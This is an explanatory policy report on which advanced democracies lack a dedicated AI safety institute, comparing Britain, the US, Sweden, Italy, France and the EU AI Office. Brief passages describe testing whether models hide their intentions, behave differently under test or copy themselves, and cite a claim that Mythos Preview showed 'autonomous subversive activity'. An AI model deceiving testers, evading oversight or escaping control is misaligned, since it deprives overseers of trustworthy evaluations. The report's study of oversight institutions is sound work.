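# Advanced democracies without a dedicated AI safety institute

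## What an AI safety institute does, and which democracies have none

An AI safety institute is a state body whose main task is the technical study and testing of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Canada, South Korea and others followed, and Germany opened an institute in August 2026. Other rich democracies left the work to agencies for cybersecurity, technical standards or research, relied on the AI Office of the European Union, or assigned it to nobody. A body's name does not reliably show whether it is such an institute. Britain now calls its body a security institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

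### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model that qualified in 2023 no longer does. Governments adopted the term in the Bletchley Declaration, signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institutes' idea of safety to that text. The signatories expected particular danger from highly capable models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They feared deliberate misuse and failures of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, because they believed that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict.

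An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Testers typically give the model tasks whose outcome they can score, let it attempt each task many times, and compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. To test a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, they may ask it to break into a mock network. To test safeguards, they act as attackers and try to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose poor prompts or gave the model too few tools. The results therefore depend heavily on who does the testing and how long they have access to the model.

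Britain's AI Security Institute lists research areas well beyond hacking and safeguards. Its staff study how reliably a model behaves as intended, and how people could keep control of a somewhat misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its makers wanted. They also test whether models can do AI research or copy themselves without human help, and how much they can change people's opinions.

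A government that neither builds nor owns a frontier model may still want such tests, because its population is exposed to the models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that most of the strongest models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. Such models are cheap and easy to adopt, and hard to control after release. The committee also cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

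Developers test their own models, but they also want to sell them. A ministry without its own testers has to take the developer's word or find another outsider to check it. The committee listed the lack of independent verification among ten gaps in the British arrangements. It also held that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. A government will struggle to judge a risk that only the developer has measured.

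Araujo and colleagues argue that this work needs a dedicated institute. They think ordinary agencies can deal with AI in their own sectors, but that the most advanced models change so quickly that governments need a specialised team to catch up. They also record the objections that such an institute may duplicate existing bodies, especially those that write standards, may neglect questions such as fairness or competitiveness, and may lose its impartiality because it is close to industry.

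### The British institute as a yardstick

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the obvious benchmark because it is the oldest such institute and was the best funded when researchers compared budgets in 2024. It is a research organisation inside the government. Its staff test leading models before and after release, inform British and allied policymakers about new capabilities and risks, and look for technical remedies, partly by giving more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

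Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million per financial year, over 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. The government promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Other countries started on a much smaller scale. The American institute had $10 million for 2024/25 and around a dozen staff, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years.

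Money explains only part of the British institute's position. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank CFG, draws on interviews with staff at several institutes. Some developers told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it had been first. CFG concedes that this evidence is anecdotal, but it fits how the institute recruited. Ministers set it up as a kind of start-up within government, and within 81 days it had hired people with long experience at the leading AI companies.

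Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT (2026), says in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. The institute also publishes its testing software, Inspect, free of charge. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, so a new institute would not have to build every tool from scratch.

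The agreements are voluntary, and UK AISI has less power than its reputation suggests. It is not a regulator and has no statutory power to obtain a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that, under voluntary cooperation, a developer can withhold a new model from the institute before release, fail to disclose an incident, or proceed as planned when it disagrees with the institute's assessment of a risk.

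In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. Reuters reported on 12 October that Washington had dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). On the same day, a British minister confirmed that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

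In an earlier response to Parliament, the British government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to bind the makers of the most powerful models, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary by the technology lawyers' society SCL. By November 2026 the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee saw the lack of a legal guarantee of access as a gap to close, but ministers have since moved away from compulsion. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, arguing that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

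A statute probably would not have prevented the September interruption. The request came from the White House, and an American developer with a British legal duty to share its model would have faced opposite demands from two governments. A statute might do more in the ordinary case, where a developer prefers not to share its model. Any smaller state that hopes to copy the British arrangement would have the same problem, with less to offer in return.

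### What counts as a dedicated institute

Counts of these institutes differ. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention similar organisations in ten other countries. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the members of the international network of testing bodies as Britain, eight other countries and the European Union. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues found comparable bodies in seven jurisdictions but put only Britain, the United States and Japan in what they called the first wave. Much of the disagreement is over whether to count bodies that do only some of the work, or that a government has announced but not yet set up.

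A dedicated institute, as the term applies below, has to pass three tests:

- **Main task.** The study and testing of frontier models is what the body is for. A regulator or a cybersecurity agency that does some of it on the side does not pass.
- **Own technical staff.** The body employs people who can design and run evaluations themselves. A secretariat that coordinates the work of others does not pass.
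- **Access to models.** The body can obtain frontier models for testing, preferably before release. A voluntary agreement is enough, since a stricter rule would exclude UK AISI.

The main-task test matters most for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Araujo and colleagues note that the Office has a unit for AI safety, treats evaluations as a core activity and represents the EU among the institutes. CFG nevertheless concluded that the Office is not an AI safety institute, because it has regulatory powers, has a far wider scope and grew out of older Commission structures. By the definition above, CFG is right about the Office as a whole, though the safety unit might qualify if it were a separate body.

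A body with regulatory power can still count as an AI safety institute. The first institutes had no such power, but a government could give some to a testing body without changing its main work. An institute can also be any size, though a very small staff will struggle to test much.

A country counts here as an advanced democracy if the World Bank classes it as a high-income economy and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, rates it "Free". This definition includes Poland, which the International Monetary Fund has long left off its narrower list of advanced economies. It excludes Singapore, which Freedom House rates "Partly Free", and Kenya, which is not a high-income economy, although both belong to the international network. Portugal, Czechia, the Baltic states and several other countries also qualify but do not appear in the table below.

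### How the model spread

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with about £100 million in funding. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its institute that same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union backed a network of institutes "to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI", leaving each government to decide what its own institute should do. CFG left Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea out of its comparison because they had not announced much detail about their plans, and it dates France's AI evaluation centre to 1 July 2024, some weeks after Seoul. Germany, Italy, France and Australia all endorsed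 the network when none of them had an institute of its own.

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. At a second meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members dropped "safety" from the title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, the UK government announced. The new name suits a narrower programme. The San Diego talks covered good practice in automated evaluations, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, described CAISI's role as advancing measurement science and advocating for US interests. The network's 2026 members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Of the eleven parties to the Seoul agreement, only Germany and Italy are not members. Germany has since opened an institute,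 which leaves Italy as the only signatory without a confirmed body of its own.

### Status in December 2026

"Unconfirmed" in the table means that the available evidence is inconclusive. An unconfirmed country is listed under "None" only because it is not on the network's membership list.

| Status in December 2026 | Country | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated institute | United Kingdom | Passes all three tests; access depends on voluntary agreements |
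| Dedicated institute | United States | CAISI, within NIST; US agencies review new models |
| Dedicated institute | Japan | Institute since February 2024; network member; access before release unconfirmed |
| Dedicated institute | Australia, Canada, South Korea | Network members; access before release unconfirmed |
| Dedicated institute | Germany | AISI Deutschland, open since 31 August 2026; staff and access unconfirmed |
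| Borderline body | France | Evaluation centre under two existing organisations; network member |
| Institute under study | Netherlands | Government study in progress in November 2026 |
| None | Italy | Backed the network in Seoul; unconfirmed |
| None | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Poland, Spain, Sweden | In the network only through the EU; unconfirmed |
| None | Israel, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Taiwan | Outside the network; unconfirmed |

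Including Germany in the first group is generous. Its institute qualifies because of the task the government gave it, and whether the institute has the people and the models to carry out that task will have to be assessed in 2027. It began work in Berlin without ceremony, according to the dpa-AFX report *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) still described the institute's scope as unsettled.

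France is harder to classify because its evaluation centre does the right kind of work but draws on Inria, the national institute for computer science, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. Araujo and colleagues also thought its purpose differed, since French policy put innovation ahead of safety and the government renamed the next summit in the series the AI Action Summit. A stricter reading of the staff test would exclude France from the countries with institutes, while a looser one would group it with Japan.

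The "None" entries need the most caution. Germany has an institute but is also absent from the network's list, so absence doesn't prove that a country has none. Membership is also weak evidence, because the network admits bodies as different as CAISI and the EU AI Office. A country under "None" may still have officials who regularly work on AI risk. Cybersecurity agencies examine AI products, and every EU member state must name national competent authorities to enforce the parts of the AI Act left to national governments. These bodies have other main tasks, which several governments see as an advantage.

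## The case for using existing cybersecurity and standards agencies

A government that wants to deal with frontier models can usually draw on a cybersecurity agency with security-cleared staff, an emergency line and industry contacts, and often on a standards or research agency with long experience of testing technology. Sweden is a good place to judge this approach because its agencies and ministers put their reasons in writing. In 2025, two state research bodies advised against a new AI safety institute. In July 2026, the government chose its signals intelligence agency to coordinate Swedish work on AI-driven cyber threats.

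### What existing agencies already have

Some tests require access to secret systems. A US official said that Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The people who run such a test need security clearances, and their results would be valuable to an attacker. A new institute could start this work only after getting its staff cleared and building secure premises, whereas Sweden's signals intelligence agency, Försvarets radioanstalt (FRA), already handles secret material every day.

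FRA also runs the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose incident team, CERT-SE, takes calls at any hour from organisations under attack. The agency therefore learns early how attackers use AI. On 30 November, CERT-SE's *AI-assisterade cyberangrepp och vikten av grundläggande cybersäkerhetsarbete* (2026) cited reports from several countries that attackers had used a tool called Artex against the energy, finance and health sectors. Artex is an open-source framework that connects AI models to hacking tools and automates the steps of a break-in. CERT-SE warned that the technical traces defenders usually look for are less useful against such fast attacks, and that organisations may need to add staff and be ready to make drastic decisions at short notice. A laboratory could measure how well the models behind Artex hack, but it would not receive victims' reports.

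Established contacts also save time. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which within a few weeks found thousands of critical software vulnerabilities, some more than twenty years old. On 23 April AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, announced a joint effort with NCSC, the Army Staff and a business defence network to find and strengthen the most exposed Swedish systems. Its *New initiative to strengthen Swedish cybersecurity* (2026) presents the speed of this response as proof that the country can mobilise. The speed shows that the organisations already knew whom to contact. It is less clear whether the effort made any system safer, since the announcement describes plans and a briefing for decision-makers.

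Cyberattacks are also a danger that Swedish agencies already face. On 11 November the government repeated its call for organisations to review their defences after attacks on refrigeration and freezer systems in Swedish shops (Regeringskansliet, *Förstärkt uppmaning om att se över cybersäkerheten*, 2026). Attackers can do this without AI, but AI reduces the skill and money they need. The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) convened a working group on the problem in May and June 2026, and the group consulted NCSC closely. Its report, *AI-driven Cyber Threats*, concludes that AI mainly makes familiar weaknesses, such as old software, weak passwords and misconfigured systems, quicker and cheaper to exploit. The remedies are also familiar, and consist of installing updates, controlling access, keeping backups and practising for incidents.

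If IVA's group is right, a country can remove much of its cyber risk without testing any AI model. An agency that persuades hospitals and municipalities to update their software may then do more good than a laboratory that ranks models by their hacking skill. This is the best argument for the Swedish approach, but it applies only to hacking. No comparable routine precautions would protect a population from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

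### Time and scarce staff

In November 2024, Sweden's AI Commission, which the government had asked for a national roadmap, proposed an independent agency for research on AI risks, with SEK 30 million (about €2.6 million) a year, a separate SEK 50 million research fund and the capacity to host a testing laboratory. When the government consulted other organisations, two that might have been natural partners for the agency opposed creating it.

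The defence research agency, FOI, agreed that AI safety was ultimately a matter for the state but advised against a new agency. FOI's *Remissvar gällande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025) lists seven existing bodies that should be central to work on AI in security-critical settings, including FRA, the armed forces, the security service and the police. FOI pointed out that the Commission had not mentioned FOI's research, and warned that the state might spend money inefficiently if it ignored such work. It also wanted the established research councils to manage any fund for AI safety, because an institute that does research should not hand out grants in the same field.

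RISE, the state-owned institute for applied research, objected mainly to how long a new institute would take to get working. In its *Remissvar avseende AI-kommissionens slutbetänkande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), it also argued that the effort would be very large. It preferred a national programme of applied research, built around an alliance RISE had already started between public and private organisations.

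Both advisers had a stake in the outcome, since FOI asked for a leading role in the work and RISE recommended its own alliance. Their doubts about a small new agency are still reasonable. The proposed budget was less than a twentieth of the British institute's, and might have paid for about twenty specialists before computing costs. Many of them would probably have come from FOI, RISE and the universities, so the agency would have done little to increase the number of people in Sweden who can test a frontier model.

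Britain's quick recruitment in 2023 weakens the argument that a new institute would be slow to start. Sweden could not simply have copied Britain, which had far more money to spend and already had a large community of AI researchers in London. But the British experience suggests that how quickly an organisation can start depends more on money and the freedom to hire than on whether it is new.

Sweden's existing agency, NCSC, also had to be built up, and took about six years to become the national hub that the government could call on in the summer of 2026. Försvarsdepartementet's *Presentationsbilder från pressträffen den 21 augusti om ny chef för NCSC* (2025), a Swedish defence ministry slide deck, describes it as a platform for cooperation between agencies from 2020 to 2024. FRA then took charge of it, a new head started in September 2025, and the ministry scheduled the transfer of the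 incident team for 2026. Opponents of a new institute can cite this as a warning that new bodies mature slowly, though supporters can reply that a government that wants the capacity in 2030 should start now.

### The assignment of 9 July 2026

The Swedish government acted three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (Regeringen, 2026), it first cited the ability of recent models to analyse code and find flaws much faster than before. Defenders can use this ability to repair their systems, but they also have less time to do so before somebody exploits a flaw. The government added that existing procedures for analysing and ranking vulnerabilities were struggling to keep up with the number of new ones.

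It gave FRA, acting through NCSC, these tasks:

- coordinate national work to prevent, detect and deal with AI-driven cyber threats
- act as the national contact point for companies that make advanced AI models
- coordinate the analysis of risks, vulnerabilities and dependencies that arise from the use of advanced models in cybersecurity, and identify what needs to be done
- work for a coordinated Swedish approach in international and European forums that deal with AI and cybersecurity.

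The government announced no new money for this work. It asked for proposals on how to continue, but these had to fit within FRA's planned budget. The minister for civil defence, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, mentioned a "billion-krona investment" in cybersecurity with NCSC at its centre, according to the trade news site Nordic Defence Sector. NCSC is therefore not short of money, but its work on AI has to compete with everything else it does.

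The government asked for an oral report by 13 November 2026. It is unconfirmed whether NCSC delivered the report on time or what it proposed. An oral report is quick and suits secret material, but it may leave no text for members of parliament or outside researchers to examine, whereas Britain's institute publishes many of its findings.

NCSC must coordinate an analysis of the risks, which could draw on tests run by others. But the government did not ask it to run evaluations, hire people for them or obtain models, and the decision does not give it access to frontier models. NCSC would therefore fail the main-task test for an AI safety institute.

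The role of contact point might eventually lead to access. Developers now have one Swedish office to call when they find a dangerous capability or plan a release, and NCSC's head, John Billow, said that the centre had a natural role in coordinating such questions. But the decision instructs a Swedish agency and places no duty on a company in California, so a contact point helps with access only if the developer chooses to cooperate. IVA's working group had just described how quickly access can disappear, citing Anthropic's suspension of access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in May 2026. The group advised organisations not to build critical defences on services that they cannot control or replace.

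An intelligence agency may also be an awkward partner for an AI developer. It can protect a company's secrets, but it may want to exploit a newly found software flaw, and the company might wonder whether the agency would report the flaw or keep it secret. Britain's national cyber security centre is part of its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, just as Sweden's is now part of FRA, but Britain put its AI institute in the civilian ministry for science and technology.

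Sweden also had British test results. In *Sweden's support for cybersecurity in the age of generative AI*, written for the Swedish group that formed in April, Bridges and Bergh Johnsson (2026) thanked NCSC, among others, for its help and cited the British institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview. Relying on British testing is a sensible division of labour for a small country, provided that the British institute keeps its access and keeps publishing its findings.

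### The September pilot

On 3 September the government gave FRA a second assignment. Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten* (2026) requires FRA to examine how Sweden could build an AI-supported national cybersecurity capability and to start a pilot with help from the armed forces. The pilot should use AI tools to support essential services in the public and private sectors, in a form that could later serve many organisations. FRA had to submit an interim report by 30 October 2026, and its final written report is due on 29 January 2027. FRA must carry out the assignment within existing and planned budgets.

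This time the government did mention testing, suggesting that the pilot might concentrate on AI-supported vulnerability analysis and on testing the defences of agencies and essential services. FRA would use a model to look for security holes in, for example, a water company's network. The company would learn what to repair, but the government would not learn whether the model could help a terrorist, deceive its users or escape its operators' control.

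FRA also has to judge whether existing AI tools and components would suit the national capability, which comes closer to evaluating models. But this means finding out whether a tool works well enough to use, whereas a safety tester tries to find the worst thing a model can do, including things no Swedish agency would ever ask of it. Some of the skills overlap, and a team that learns to run models against real networks would have a head start if the government later asked it to measure the models' hacking ability.

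The Swedish government took as its model Britain's Cyber Shield, a plan by GCHQ and the British cyber security centre to use autonomous and semi-autonomous AI systems for national defence. Sweden has begun to copy Britain's AI-supported defence of networks, but not its institute for testing AI models. Britain evidently did not think that defending networks with AI made the institute unnecessary.

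### Italy's division of work

Article 20 of Italy's Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025 names two existing agencies as the national authorities for AI. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes innovation, and it accredits and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems comply with the rules. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises AI systems, with powers to inspect and penalise, and serves as Italy's contact point for the EU institutions. The supervisors of banks, securities markets and insurers keep their responsibilities in their own sectors.

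The law also requires AgID and ACN to run shared sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can test AI systems before selling them. A committee in the prime minister's office, which includes the heads of both agencies, coordinates the work.

Unlike Sweden's NCSC and the British institute, ACN has legal power over companies. Defenders of existing agencies rightly count this as an advantage, because a new research institute would have to wait for parliament to grant it similar powers. But ACN's powers cover AI systems in use or on the market, such as a program that sorts job applications, while the EU's AI Act leaves the supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission. Italy has divided enforcement of the AI Act between the two agencies, but Article 20 of its AI law does not assign either of them an AI safety institute's work of studying what a frontier model can do before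 its release.

### Institutes inside other organisations

Another good argument for using existing agencies is that several recognised institutes are part of older organisations. The American centre, CAISI, belongs to the standards agency NIST. Japan placed its institute's secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on cybersecurity and software standards. Singapore, included here only to show how an institute can be organised, gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

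France went furthest in avoiding a new structure. In January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, without making it a separate legal entity. INESIA links Inria and LNE with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and with PEReN, a government unit of data experts who support regulators. The prime minister's office for defence and national security coordinates it together with the economy ministry.

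The American case shows that a standards agency can host a serious testing body. The institute began with around a dozen staff, but by August 2024 it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. Later that year, it and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of the performance and security weaknesses of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

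By 2026 the American government had better access to frontier models than any other government and wanted to see new ones first, as Saillofest reported in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (2026). It holds this position mainly because the leading developers are American companies, which the White House can pressure in ways the Swedish and Italian governments cannot. NIST's place within the government has little to do with it, and a Swedish standards agency with the same legal form would have none of this leverage.

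NIST's long tradition of open technical work has not guaranteed openness about frontier models either. ICTjournal's *Modèles IA de pointe* (2026) reported in July that the criteria American authorities used to evaluate the most advanced models remained largely unknown. Governments that rely on American results therefore cannot check the basis for them.

In September 2024 Japan's AI safety institute published guides on what to examine in a safety evaluation and on how to carry out red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The guides help companies and ministries that use AI, but they do not measure how dangerous a particular model is. Singapore led joint exercises in which members of the international network tested models in several languages and then tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The exercises improved the testing methods and revealed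 problems that tests in English would miss. It is unconfirmed whether either country regularly receives frontier models before release, or how many staff each country's institute now has.

In France, the work of INESIA's members has advanced unevenly. When researchers published AI-assisted advances on mathematical problems that bear on encryption, ANSSI issued an opinion within days on what they meant for cryptography. ANSSI has had encryption specialists for years, and few new institutes could have done the same. But in August 2026 the agency faced heavy demand for assessments of products that contain AI and was looking for an outside contractor to check its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). Seeking a second opinion is good practice, but it also suggests that long experience with ordinary software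 had not given ANSSI a settled method for AI.

Inria has launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reported in October. That is more than five times the annual budget that the AI Commission proposed for a Swedish institute, though the French sum covers the whole programme. France has avoided the cost of a new legal entity but still has to pay for the research.

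The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, offers the most direct evidence that a cybersecurity agency can get access to frontier models. In September 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, after negotiations between Brussels and the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Gouin-Peyrot reported in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two leading American developers were evidently willing to give their models to an agency that is not called an AI safety institute.

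However, ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had promised it, and by then the company had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which remained closed to the agency, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Euronews also noted the delay in its headline, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA represents a market of about 450 million people, so a single member state's cybersecurity agency could hardly count on faster access, but a new national institute in the same country might fare no better.

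These cases partly support the claim that organisational form does not matter. A testing body can work inside a standards agency, an IT agency or a university, and a network of existing organisations can at least do useful research. In each country, though, the government gave a named body the task of evaluating AI. Sweden's government gave NCSC the task of coordinating cybersecurity, so NCSC's current role is not comparable to that of CAISI inside NIST, though a future Swedish testing unit inside FRA would be.

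### Harms outside cybersecurity

The main objection to the Swedish approach is that a cybersecurity agency will look for cybersecurity problems. All of NCSC's tasks in the July assignment concern cyber threats or the use of AI in cybersecurity, except its role as contact point for developers. The assignment does not cover biological misuse, a model that acts against its operators' wishes, or wider harms to society such as mass manipulation.

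RISE opposed an institute, but one of its arguments supports this objection. It insisted that AI safety and cybersecurity are different subjects that need different experts. Cybersecurity deals with intrusions and attacks by hostile people. AI safety, as RISE defined it, includes bias, misuse and weaknesses in algorithms and data, and aims at AI that does no harm and does not exceed its purpose. An expert in network defence would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work without a biologist's help.

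Supporters of using existing agencies usually reply that a government can widen one agency's remit or share the work among several. For biological misuse this is plausible. FOI already does research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so Sweden has scientists who know the subject and can handle secret information. They would also need access to the models, and colleagues who know how to draw out a model's full abilities. When the US government renamed its institute CAISI in 2025, it told the institute to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This suggests that a standards agency with no history as a biological defence laboratory can take on such work when its government asks.

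Loss of control fits less easily into an existing agency. Testers must check whether a model hides its intentions, behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, or could copy itself to another computer. Incident teams see only what has already gone wrong, and police look for a human culprit. Robert Bridges of AI Sweden said in April that Mythos Preview had shown a capacity for "autonomous subversive activity" as well as offensive cyber skills, so the Swedish organisations that reacted to the model were aware of the problem. Three months later, the government wrote an assignment that covered hacking but not loss of control.

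Social harms raise the opposite difficulty, because many agencies can claim responsibility for part of them. A data protection authority may deal with privacy, an equality body with discrimination and a psychological defence agency with foreign propaganda. Each knows its field better than a new institute would. But if a single model causes harm in all these fields, each agency has to discover the problem separately, and probably none has the staff to test the model itself. A shared technical team would help, wherever the government put it.

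Widening the remit is therefore sound in principle, but it removes much of the case for using existing agencies, which rests on speed, low cost and staff already in post. An agency that takes on biological risks and loss of control needs new specialists, computing power and agreements with developers, just as a new institute would. It saves the cost of separate management and can use existing secure premises, but it still has to compete for the same scarce staff. Germany opened an institute even though it already had a strong cybersecurity agency, the BSI.

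The reply also depends on Sweden extending the work beyond cyber defence, which it has not publicly decided to do. The September assignment, given two months after the first, added more work on cyber defence but nothing on other risks. FRA could recommend a broader task when it submits its final report in January 2027, but the government has asked it only how AI can help defend Swedish networks.

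## The case for leaving frontier models to the EU AI Office

EU governments have a legal reason for not testing frontier models themselves. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, only the European Commission may enforce the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. A Swedish or Dutch minister can therefore argue that the Commission's AI Office is already responsible for the work and that a national institute would repeat it. Norway and Switzerland can't make this argument because they are not EU members. For member states, its value depends on what the Office can find out about a model and how much of that it shares with national governments.

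### The Commission's powers over models

The EU amended the 2024 AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify the rules, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) combines the old and new wording in a single text. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models and tells it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office is legally a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, so it has no more independence from the Commission's political leaders than any other department.

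Every maker of a general-purpose model has some duties under this chapter, such as keeping technical documentation. Makers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Office checks whether they do.

An inquiry normally starts with a request under Article 91, which lets the Commission ask a developer for its documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The Office can hold informal talks first, which the AI Act calls a structured dialogue.

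Article 92 allows the Office to test the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may do this if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks "at Union level". It can ask for access through an API (an interface that lets one program use another) or by other technical means, including the source code. It may also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

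Outside scientists can prompt such an investigation. Article 90 lets the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel has to give its reasons, and the Office then decides whether to use its powers.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Article 93 also lets it restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the substantive rules or refusing access to a model. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the developer can then challenge the fine in the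 EU's Court of Justice.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline matters little at the frontier because most of those models are now out of date.

### What remains with national authorities

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product that people use. A bank's program for judging loan applicants is a system, and it may run on a model the bank bought from somebody else. Member states enforce the rules for most systems, including high-risk ones used in areas such as hiring, education and lending. They also enforce the Act's bans, such as the ban on manipulative AI.

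The July amendments reduced national authorities' role by giving the Office sole responsibility for most systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include some systems provided by financial institutions, police forces and border agencies.

The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), a letter to the lower house of parliament dated 20 April, set out how the Dutch government would organise its part of the supervision. The government proposed ten market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market. The data protection authority would police nearly all the banned practices and most of the high-risk areas. The central bank (DNB) and the financial markets authority (AFM) would supervise AI in financial institutions,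 and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) would be the contact point for Brussels. The government wanted companies to deal, where possible, with supervisors they already knew.

The letter's only sentence on the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini assigns them to the Commission. The ministers were dividing up the tasks in the Act and did not discuss whether the Netherlands should test models itself. By November the Dutch government was studying the idea of an institute, so its deference in April looks more like a reading of the law than a considered decision against having one.

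On 12 June, Sweden named its authorities under the AI Act: the post and telecom authority, the privacy authority, the financial supervisor, the medicines agency and the accreditation body (Regeringskansliet, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen*, 2026). The list includes neither FRA nor FOI, so the officials who enforce the Act work for different organisations from those who follow the most dangerous uses of frontier models.

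In 2023, before the Act was final, Spain created AESIA, the Spanish agency for the supervision of artificial intelligence, to see that AI systems in Spain follow the rules. Ireland divided enforcement among its existing regulators and planned a national AI office to coordinate them from August 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the Irish office opened on time, or whether AESIA does any work on frontier models beyond what the Act requires.

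Ireland may nevertheless receive more information than most member states. Several American technology companies have their European headquarters there, and when the AI Office receives a report of a serious incident involving a high-risk system it supervises, it must pass the report to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. The other 26 governments have no right to those reports.

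None of these bodies passes the main-task test for an AI safety institute. A Dutch inspector examining a recruitment program checks whether it treats applicants fairly and whether its maker kept the right records. The inspector has a right to the program's documentation and training data, but may have to request information about the general-purpose model inside it from the AI Office.

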